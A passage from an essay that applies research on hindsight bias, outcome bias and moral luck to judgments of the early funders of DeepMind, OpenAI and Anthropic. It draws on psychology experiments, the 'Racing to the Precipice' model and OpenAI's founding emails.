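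Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the statement's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a warning about race dynamics that was one of many considerations for a funder in 2015 can look decisive in 2026.

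Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it. That can reverse a verdict. In the invented example of the two labs, one careful and one that would set off a race, backing a lab was better than funding safety research if the chance of a race was below about 7%. Suppose the funder's evidence put that chance at 5%. The investment is worth 45 on average, against 20 for the safety research. If hindsight doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, the chance seems to be 9.5% and the investment seems to be worth about −5. A critic sincerely applying a fair standard would then condemn a decision that was sound on the evidence.

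Knowing the result also distorts memory. Blank and colleagues describe a study in which Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When people later tried to recall their predictions, they remembered them as more accurate than they were. Someone who followed AI in 2015 and now says they foresaw the race may be honest but wrong about what they expected.

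Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect among 890 people in 2021, but Pinto did not find one in 2024, and neither did Seda and colleagues in 2025, who concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. There is other evidence for hindsight bias. Blank and colleagues counted more than 150 articles and chapters on it by 2007, and newer experiments on blame have found it with different stories. But the failed replications are a good reason not to assume that the effect is 10.8 points, or a doubling of the odds, in every case.

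### Marking a decision down when the odds are known

Fischhoff's students had to estimate the odds themselves. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether results also sway people who are told the odds. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to perform a bypass on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

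The students rated the decision itself on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time, the failed one higher 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, spaced apart, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

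Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, and one was unsure. The seven had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well, and so had all four students who believed they had ignored the results.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to investing. Students rated a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. They were told that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble and that the man knew nothing more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on what would have happened had he chosen differently. If he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have failed and 9.3 when it would have paid off. Knowing the outcome may likewise make Thiel look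 wiser, and people who turned down DeepMind shares in 2011 look more foolish, than their reasons justify.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. Psychologists often measure such gaps with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Here *d* was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did.

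But only 44 of these participants said that results should not count, and even those 44 gave a higher rating after a success. Most of the others thought it was right to take the result into account, so it is less clear that they were making a mistake by their own standards.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect the same verdict. Someone might first overestimate how likely a race looked when OpenAI's donors gave their money, and then think worse of the donors because the race happened. Showing that person the true odds would correct only the first error.

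### Seeing one case or both

The heart operation case is about whether a decision was good, not whether someone is to blame. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), asked about blame, using a story much like Nagel's example of the running bath. Anna is filling a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes, and he drowns. Beth does exactly the same, but her son is still standing by the tub when she returns.

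In one study, 196 people each read about one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna judged her more harshly than the others judged Beth on all four questions, which were how wrong her action was, how permissible it was, how much she was to blame and how much punishment she deserved. Another 95 people read about both mothers and rated each, and the vast majority thought Anna and Beth were equally to blame.

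Kneer and Machery conclude that philosophers have been trying to explain an intuition that most people do not have. Of the three claims about Nora and Hugh, most people reject the one that says Hugh is more to blame, as long as they think about both investors at once. If this is right, many people who blame Hugh do so because they have heard only about him. The real funders are in much the same position, because people who read about OpenAI's donors rarely read about Vicarious's backers at the same time.

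People also seem to dislike this kind of luck when it affects criminals. Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, discusses an Indiana man who stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, then repented and rushed him to hospital. The uncle survived, but if he had died, almost every American state would have given the nephew no credit for trying to save him. In experiments with 479 people, Skoczeń found that participants thought it unjust for responsibility to depend on whether such a rescue attempt succeeds.

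*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports later side-by-side experiments in which about a quarter of people still blamed the lucky and unlucky agents differently. A majority can be wrong about ethics, so these results cannot refute a philosopher who sides with the minority. But they do weaken Moore's argument, which starts from the stronger guilt and resentment that people supposedly feel when someone causes harm.

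### How a bad result turns into blame

Kneer and Skoczeń preregistered ten experiments, recording their plans before collecting data from 2,043 participants. In the main story, Ms. Russel houses her strawberry pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

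People who read that the river flooded thought a flood had been more likely. They were also more inclined to say that Ms. Russel should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is how Kneer and Skoczeń defined negligence, and they blamed her more. After controlling for people's answers about probability and negligence, the researchers found no detectable effect of the flood itself on blame. They infer that knowing the result makes the harm seem to have been more likely, so the person seems negligent for ignoring it and therefore more to blame. Only the first step is mistaken, because it would have been negligent to ignore a flood that really was likely.

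Kneer and Machery found no sign in their experiments that participants believed the unlucky agent knew more than the lucky one. Participants did think that the unlucky agent should have seen the risk, as many people now say the funders should have.

A statistical pattern like this does not prove that people reason in that order. The psychologist Mark Alicke and colleagues have argued that people blame first, because of the result, and then look for negligence to justify the blame. Kneer and Skoczeń have some evidence against that explanation. When they told people the probability of a flood in one experiment, the effect of the result on blame fell by almost half.

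For punishment, by contrast, only about a third of the flood's effect came through perceived probability and negligence, and the rest was direct. Even when people saw a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side, only 49% thought both deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that this is because punishment also has practical purposes, such as deterring others. This fits Enoch and Marmor's view that equally blameworthy people can deserve different reactions. Someone who thinks Hugh is no more to blame than Nora but should give more money to safety work is not necessarily showing hindsight bias.

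Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, also found that perceived negligence was central. In their story, a man called Garmess hears a noise in his house and kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. In the original 1989 study, people rated Garmess's blame at 3.6 out of 10 for killing the burglar and 5.8 for killing the friend. In 2023, the researchers gave the story to 300 people and also varied whether he had a gun or a baseball bat. The victim's identity and the weapon made little difference, but people who thought Garmess had been negligent judged him much more harshly. In a second experiment, with 241 people, the result had a strong direct effect on punishment, though people usually punished him severely only if they also thought he had been negligent.

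The assumptions people make when they lack information may matter even more for the funders. In an earlier study, Nobes and Martin told some people that a woman who caused an accident had been careless, and told others nothing about how careful she had been. The two groups judged her equally negligent. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding OpenAI, but private investors seldom publish theirs, and readers who know nothing about an investor's due diligence may assume there was none.

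Blame depends on much more than results. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robbennolt in which the average correlation between the severity of an outcome and blame was 0.17, so severity would account for only about 3% of the variation in blame. Nobes and colleagues also leave open whether people who infer negligence from a bad result are biased or sensibly updating their beliefs.

### Three remedies

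Simply warning people about hindsight bias does not help much, according to Blank and colleagues. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three other remedies.

One approach, having people estimate the probability before they learned the result, had little effect. In the flood story, *d* for blame fell from 0.70 to 0.56, which could easily be chance. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, it rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

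Thinking about other possible results worked better. Among participants who read both endings of the flood story before learning which had happened, the ending had no detectable effect on how likely they thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought Ms. Russel was. Its effect on blame fell by about half. In the speeding story, the effect on blame also became undetectable.

The remaining remedy was an expert witness who told a court that there had been a 5% chance of a flood. People then gave similar answers about probability and negligence whether or not the river had flooded, and knowing the result again had a much smaller effect on blame. But more than half still put the probability above 5%.

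| Flood story | Effect of the flood on blame (*d*) | Effect on punishment (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| One ending, no remedy | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| People estimate the probability first | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| An expert gives the probability as 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| One ending, no remedy (new participants) | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| People read both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| People compare two farmers side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

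People judging DeepMind's investors already know what happened, so the first remedy comes too late for them. A foundation that funds a lab today could still write down its estimate for others to read later.

Imagining other results is much easier than ignoring the known one. Before blaming Thiel for DeepMind, a critic could ask what they think of his investment in Vicarious, and whether they would still blame him for DeepMind if it had ended as Vicarious did. An admirer could test their praise in the same way.

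An expert estimate of the risk is the hardest remedy to provide. A hydrologist can estimate the chance of a flood from years of records, but there have been too few AGI labs to calculate how often they start a race. An expert who gave an estimate in 2026 would also know the result, and could be just as biased as everyone else. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose such experts carefully because their estimates are so influential. A defender's unrealistically low estimate could make a careless funder look careful.

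### When the person is an investor

In *Moral luck in investment contexts*, Max and Uhl (2023) studied a case more like the funders'. In April 2020 they asked 367 people in the United States about Amanda Roberts, who manages finances for a bank, a car company or a municipality. After consulting advisers, she buys complex financial products whose price depends on the price of oil. Oil prices change sharply over the following years, and her employer makes either a large profit or a heavy loss.

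Participants rated her behaviour from 0 (very moral) to 100 (very immoral). The average rating was 31 after a profit and 37 after a loss, a small difference (*d* of about 0.27). Even after a loss, participants on average considered her behaviour more moral than immoral.

Participants also had to say whether Roberts had been investing, speculating or gambling. After a profit, 45% chose "investing", compared with 33% after a loss. But the result had no detectable effect on people who chose a word before they rated her morally. Max and Uhl think judging the decision morally changed how people saw it. If so, a writer who calls an early investment in an AI lab a "gamble" may be expressing a moral verdict more than describing the investment.

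In a second study, 368 other people judged Roberts before they knew the result. Max and Uhl then told them whether she had made a profit or a loss, and invited them to reconsider. The average immorality score rose by 0.6 points after a profit and 5.4 points after a loss. Among the 180 people who learned of a loss, 20 changed their description from "investing" to "speculating" or "gambling", compared with 5 of the 188 who learned of a profit.

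Max and Uhl's participants had already given a verdict, and the result was the only thing they had learned since. They could have ignored it, but some made their judgment harsher. Max and Uhl conclude that participants knowingly let the result count. This conflicts with Kneer and Machery's view that people mostly stop blaming the unlucky more than the lucky when they can think about it properly.

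The two sides conflict less than they seem to, partly because one reports averages and the other emphasises majorities. Of the people who learned of a loss, 87% did not change how they described the decision. A minority who think results matter could have produced most of the change in Max and Uhl's study, and the differences in blame that remained when Kneer and Skoczeń's participants compared two people.

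Reconsidering one case is also different from comparing two, and Max and Uhl never showed anyone a lucky Roberts beside an unlucky one. Their method was closer to having people estimate the probability first, which also did little to reduce blame in the flood story. When researchers announce a result and ask people to think again, some people may assume they are meant to take it into account.

The story about Roberts also differs in giving no odds. Some participants may have inferred from the loss that the products were riskier than they had seemed, which might be reasonable. Max and Uhl did not ask participants how likely a loss had been, so their data cannot show how many thought this way.

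Even with these qualifications, Max and Uhl's findings count against the view that all outcome effects disappear on reflection. Aiyer and colleagues' participants also mostly said that results should count. The evidence that people reject luck when they think carefully is strongest for judgments of blame, and for people who see both cases. It is much weaker for judgments of whether an investment was moral or a decision was good.

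How to argue with someone who condemns a funder because of the result depends on their reasoning. If they have overestimated how likely a race looked beforehand, evidence from the time might change their mind. If they know the odds and still believe that results matter, they have taken a side in the debate over resultant luck, and the reply needs to be a philosophical argument.

### From farmers to funders of AI labs

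None of these researchers asked people to judge the funders of AI labs. Even Amanda Roberts is an imperfect comparison, because the only result in her story is whether her employer makes money. Anthropic's early investors bought shares that became far more valuable, but critics say the public is now in more danger. If people treat these investors like Roberts, the profit should make their decision seem more moral. If people treat them like Ms. Russel, the AI race should make it seem more negligent. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

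The stories are also only a few sentences long, and one person makes the important choice. Many investors, researchers and managers contributed to the race between AI labs, which could reduce the blame that any one funder gets. A critic who follows the news also has thousands of facts to choose from, which could strengthen hindsight bias by making it easier to find some that seem to have pointed to a race all along.

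Everyone agrees that three people died in the flood story, but people who judge the early funders disagree about whether the results are good or bad, and the worst harms that critics fear have not happened. Hindsight bias might still affect their judgments, because Fischhoff's students raised their estimates for false endings they believed as well as for the true one. Someone who feels certain that AI will end in disaster might therefore judge the funders as though the disaster had already happened, and someone certain of a golden age might make the opposite mistake. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes a related danger, that people who find the past unsurprising may be too confident about what comes next.

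Hindsight bias explains some criticisms of the funders better than others. Ms. Russel thought there would be no flood, so people who blame her have to decide whether she should have known better. Torres's charge that Tallinn and Musk acted against their own fears of AGI depends instead on what they believed when they funded the labs, which a critic can check without estimating how likely a bad outcome was. But believing AGI is dangerous is different from believing that one's own investment will start a race, and hindsight can still make the risk of a race seem more obvious than it was.

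Documents from the time are better evidence of what people expected than their later memories, because hindsight cannot change an email a funder wrote in 2015. It can still influence which emails a reader in 2026 considers important.

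## What could the backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have foreseen?

People who say the early funders should have seen it coming can mean three things. They may mean the funders should have known that advanced AI could be dangerous, that paying for a new lab could speed up a race, or that events would go roughly as they did, with language models succeeding, a nonprofit turning commercial and investors putting in tens of billions of dollars.

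A funder can foresee one of these without the others. Someone sure AI is dangerous may never ask how existing labs will react to a new lab. A funder could also have expected a race without knowing it would be to build chatbots, much as Ms. Russel could have expected a flood without knowing which week it would rain.

The main question is whether the funders could have foreseen the AI race, since that is what critics mainly blame them for. Enoch and Marmor hold drunk drivers responsible for the sort of harm drunk driving can cause. By that standard, a funder could be responsible for the race without having predicted ChatGPT, but a general fear of AI would not be enough to make them responsible.

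The evidence is better for some funders than for others. OpenAI's founders argued by email, and a lawsuit has made many of the emails public. DeepMind's investors mostly explained themselves in interviews years later, when they knew what had become of the company.

### DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

Tallinn was afraid of AI before he invested in it. In a 2023 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he recalled discovering the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine smarter than people might destroy them. Tallinn met Yudkowsky, looked for flaws in the argument, found none and sent money to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

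Semafor dates Tallinn's meeting with Yudkowsky to March 2009, the year before DeepMind began, which fits Tallinn's own account that his fears came before his investment. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead reported that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn afraid, in which case he was not acting against any fears when he bought the shares.

Tallinn also recalls that he wanted influence over companies that might build something dangerous but did not want to speed them up, so he tried to own "just enough to have a voice". His small stake in DeepMind is consistent with this. But he gave this account in the spring of 2023, when he was campaigning for a pause in AI development and had reason to remember himself as cautious.

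If the memory is accurate, Tallinn foresaw that money could accelerate a lab. That is close to foreseeing a race, but few rivals existed in 2011, and he was funding some of them himself. He told Cognitive Revolution that he invested in Vicarious at about the same time, and in a few other groups trying to build AGI. In 2026 this can look like funding several sides of a race, but in 2011 it may have looked like a way to get a voice in every company that might matter when he could not tell which one would.

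The evidence about Musk is thinner. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (unrelated to OpenAI's donor Reid Hoffman) quoted an account of an early conversation between Musk and Hassabis. Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory and said he was working on artificial superintelligence. Musk replied that this was one reason to colonise Mars, so that people would have somewhere to go if AI turned on them. Hassabis said the AI would follow them there. The conversation shows an awareness of danger, but in this account neither man mentions competing labs.

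Thiel said publicly in 2009 that he feared superhuman AI would arrive too late. This is better evidence because he said it before he invested. It suggests he would have counted faster progress as a benefit. A critic who objects to that view disagrees with Thiel about what is good, and proving that he foresaw faster progress would not settle the disagreement.

Success looked uncertain even to researchers who took AGI very seriously. In October 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote that organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which routes were most likely to lead to it. Many people in the field were more dismissive. Even in 2017, one commenter under Hoffman's essay wrote that most machine-learning researchers considered people who worried about superintelligence "uneducated cranks". Another, who had worked at a machine-learning startup, said colleagues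 there took the problem seriously but thought it was far off, because their models still struggled to understand ordinary language. Anonymous comments are weak evidence about a whole profession, but these are consistent with the boredom that DeepMind met among venture capitalists.

Long odds reduce the expected harm of an investment. Suppose an investor in 2011 gave DeepMind a 1% chance of getting anywhere near AGI, and thought success would have a 20% chance of setting off a race. The chance of funding a race was then 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 500. Most people would accept a one-in-500 chance of an ordinary business going wrong. But Tallinn believed that AI might end human life, so he should have taken those odds seriously.

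Nobody seems to have foreseen how events would unfold. Tallinn said in 2023 that there had been no way to know five or ten years earlier that large language models would take over the field. The amount of money needed may be a partial exception. According to a 2026 Axios report on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Hassabis already knew when he sold DeepMind to Google that the race would go to whoever could afford it. He and Suleyman later recruited Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making the company independent again. But a biography written after its subject has done well is the sort of source that hindsight can distort most, and Hassabis, as the founder, had a much better view than his investors.

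### What happens when another team joins a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a mathematical account of how a new lab might make AI more dangerous. It was publicly available by the end of 2013. At least two of DeepMind's three funding rounds had closed by then, but OpenAI did not start until two years later.

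In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

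A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's perfectly safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One team then considers lowering its *s* by a tiny amount, *ε*.

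The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning gives the team an expected value of *s*, and losing to a rival gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so beating the rival is worth the difference, *se*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *εse*/*μ*. The cut hurts the team only if the team would have won anyway, because it then raises by *ε* the chance that the team's AI causes a disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

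Every team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They stop where the two are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or never start if *μ* is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

More teams make this worse because each one has less to lose from its own carelessness. A team's carelessness harms it only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is half of them with two teams but a fifth with five, while the attraction of beating the others is just as strong.

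Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Adding teams to a race can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than haste. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that version of the model, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

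Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research in 2013 was close to the version of their model in which no team knows any team's capability. A donor who applied that model in 2015 would therefore have expected a new lab to increase the danger, unless it also made the labs less hostile to one another. That was a real possibility. At *μ* = 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster, but three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33% chance. The paper suggests sharing discoveries as a way to build trust, and OpenAI's founders promised to share theirs.

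The percentages come from invented inputs, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats all teams as alike, whereas some funders believed they were paying for a lab that would stay careful when others did not. Such a lab would insist on *s* = 1, which subtracts the most from its score, so it could win only if it were much more capable than the rest.

Tallinn was close to this work. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, announced that Shulman had contributed to the paper while a research fellow there, and Kahn lists Tallinn as a donor to both MIRI and the Oxford institute. Kahn also names Musk as a funder of the Oxford institute but does not say when Musk began giving. Someone who pays for research has a poor excuse for not knowing its argument, though paying for it does not prove that they have read it.

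### OpenAI's founding, 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

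A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern the project together. Musk agreed to everything. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board to approve any release of technology that might endanger humanity.

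The founders had thought about danger, and their case for a new lab depended on their belief that a contest had already begun. From the first email, they expected to compete with Google.

OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began the day OpenAI was announced, 11 December 2015. Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer the next day to try to kill the new lab. He wanted to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year in response, and by February the founding team had received a $100,000 raise. That month Musk wrote that they needed a strong sense of urgency and had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a true artificial mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

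A donor who saw these emails would have known that the new lab and DeepMind were putting pressure on each other and that the people in charge wanted to move fast, although bidding for researchers is different from skipping safety tests. Most donors did not see the emails, but Musk wrote some of them.

Defenders of the donors can point to the same emails. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, so the big companies were already fighting over talent before OpenAI existed. Musk also feared something worse than a race, and wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summed up Musk's concern as a fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

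In the race model's terms, Musk's enmity was close to 1, the level at which adding a team does a great deal of harm and hopes that OpenAI would calm its rivals look weakest. Yet if Musk was right about DeepMind, the alternative to a race was a single company in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Musk and his critics disagree partly about which of these was the greater danger. The emails cannot settle that, but they do show that he entered the race knowingly.

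Musk's fear of AI was a minority view among technology executives. In April 2016 a journalist told Musk's office that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called such fears "hysterical". A corporate donor such as Infosys could have found plenty of respectable people who thought there was nothing to worry about.

The donors could hardly have predicted what OpenAI would do, because its own researchers did not. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they were "doing pretty badly with language right now". He said that AI lacked key ideas, and that big computer clusters helped but mattered less than top people. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run large experiments quickly. In a timeline published during its fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017, more than a year after the founding pledges, that it would need billions of dollars.

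Sutskever's forecasts of July 2017 show how hard prediction was. He expected that within three years AI would consistently win programming competitions, prove a long-open theorem and power convincing chatbots. He was right about the direction, but his dates were mostly too early. He also wrongly expected robotics to be completely solved in that time, and OpenAI to fix the problem of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August. He believed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone has since raised.

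OpenAI's shift toward commerce was easier to foresee, at least for Musk. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better than the structure Altman had planned. By July 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, was proposing that OpenAI become a for-profit business the following year. Donors outside that group had only the public announcement to go on, which promised a nonprofit free of any need to make money.

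### The warnings OpenAI's backers received

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published the best-known early criticism, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. It opens with a parable in which far-sighted people in 1920 worry that one country will get the atomic bomb and rule the world. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but a small mistake with it destroys a hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

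Alexander imagined two AI researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because testing takes time, so the hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

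The argument depends on AI improving so suddenly that nobody has time to correct mistakes, and on AI being hard to control. Alexander gave the example of a program that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and far cleverer than people by 1 February. He thought OpenAI's plan to spread AI widely would make sense if progress were slow and control easy. But he did not think its founders had shown that the danger of one company controlling AI was great enough to justify the risk.

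He objected mainly to openness and did not accuse OpenAI of starting a race. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was already intensifying, with several careless teams moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like a desperate attempt to put someone careful in the lead, and its donors would give much the same defence. He also noted that Musk, Altman and Thiel were involved despite being well informed about AI risk, and hoped they knew something he did not.

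Within weeks, on 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. He warned that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Earlier releases of the email blacked out the sender's name, but the version in Internal Tech Emails shows that it was Hassabis. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, reposted the essay on its website as *Should AI Be Open?*

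Hassabis ran the lab that OpenAI meant to challenge, so Musk had some reason to discount his advice, but Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". OpenAI later published the exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to give all its science away.

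Sutskever had answered the objection about openness, since a lab that keeps its methods secret does not hand them to Dr. Amoral. But such a lab is still another competitor, and nobody in the exchange addressed Alexander's remark about the heated competition.

No donor could have read the essay before the pledges of 11 December. But Musk was still making payments on his pledge in 2017, and from January 2016 onwards he knew that serious people thought OpenAI might make the world less safe.

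Hoffman's 2017 essay is more directly about the race. In the first of two possibilities he considered, DeepMind and OpenAI were working on methods that could lead to superintelligence, and OpenAI's existence made an arms race more likely. DeepMind had enjoyed a comfortable lead that would have let it stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but a credible competitor took away that freedom. Each team would also trust itself more than the other. If one began to hurry, its rival might release an AI that was probably safe because it feared what the hurried team was about to release.

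If instead the labs' methods were a dead end, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money and attention away from research on controlling AI. Hoffman thought this case was more likely. He also wrote that among the many people worried about AI risk with whom he had discussed OpenAI, he had not found one who would defend the original idea as their own opinion. His acquaintances were not a random sample, but OpenAI's founders had hoped to win over people with these worries.

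Hoffman criticised Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI after it was made. OpenAI's founding donors could not have read his argument when they gave, but Anthropic's investors had four years to read it before they invested.

### Anthropic, 2021

Anthropic's investors could also learn from OpenAI. In March 2019 the nonprofit added a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and in February 2020 a magazine profile made tensions within OpenAI public. Then some of its senior staff left to found Anthropic. An investor in 2021 could suspect from these events, even without a mathematical model, that a safety-minded lab might end up competing like the others.

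The precedent could also support investing. Anthropic's founders had seen what went wrong at OpenAI and could try to design a company that would resist the same pressures. But even if the new lab were more careful, a third strong lab might still put more pressure on the other two.

Tallinn knew the people well. Semafor reports that he met Amodei and others at OpenAI regularly and offered to support its safety research, though he put no money into it. Kahn, writing six months before Anthropic's first funding round, called him an early backer of OpenAI, which seems to be a mistake. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately.

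Tallinn's comment that Anthropic's creation was "proliferation" dates from 2023, so it is a recollection of how he felt two years earlier. He has also written, again after the fact, that he worried about appearing to endorse a new lab and discussed the matter at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's director. He still invested, partly because he thought other investors would have supplied the money anyway.

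If this is right, Tallinn foresaw the risk of a race and consulted people likely to object, so nobody can accuse him of failing to ask. But he also cannot say that the race surprised him, and any defence of his decision has to show that the risk was worth taking or that his money added little to it.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written about the dangers of AI since long before Anthropic existed, was invited to invest in the same round and refused. Dai has explained that investing would have signalled that another AI lab was a good idea for safety and that Anthropic's leaders would probably be careful enough. Dai believed neither, and suspected that the company had invited several people known for worrying about AI to gain their implicit endorsement.

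Dai's opinion of the leaders came partly from a private document by Amodei called "The Big Blob of Compute". Owning shares would also have created a conflict of interest, making it harder to think and speak about Anthropic impartially. As Dai remembers the terms, small investors would have had no influence, because their money would have gone into a separate vehicle whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI.

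This last point undermines one common defence of early funders, that they invested to gain influence. Tallinn could say this of himself, but an investor on the terms Dai describes would have been buying only a financial stake and lending the company a reputation.

### What the refusals prove

One way to test whether a risk was foreseeable is to look at people who chose differently on similar evidence. If someone turned down an investment because it might contribute to an AI race, then at least one person could see that risk from the evidence, but this doesn't show that every careful person would have seen it.

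Whether a refusal to fund a lab shows foresight depends on the reason for it. Venture capitalists who rejected DeepMind in 2011 because AI bored them foresaw nothing about a race. We can learn little from Tallinn's decision not to fund OpenAI, because Semafor does not report his reasons.

It also matters when someone gave the reasons. Dai's earliest known public mention of the refusal dates from 2023, after ChatGPT had made the competition obvious. Dai has said that it seemed wrong to discuss a private document in public before then. That is plausible, but hindsight could still have sharpened the memory. Alexander's and Hoffman's essays are stronger evidence because they are dated before the outcome.

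Selection bias is a bigger problem. Suppose 40 new AI companies each have one sceptic who refuses to invest for fear of starting a race, and only one of the companies goes on to start one while the rest fade away. Journalists will find the sceptic who turned down the successful company, and that person will seem to have foreseen the race. Nobody will interview the other 39, who gave the same warning and were wrong. As a group, the sceptics were right one time in 40. Someone may have refused to invest in Vicarious for the same reason, but no one has any reason to remember that person.

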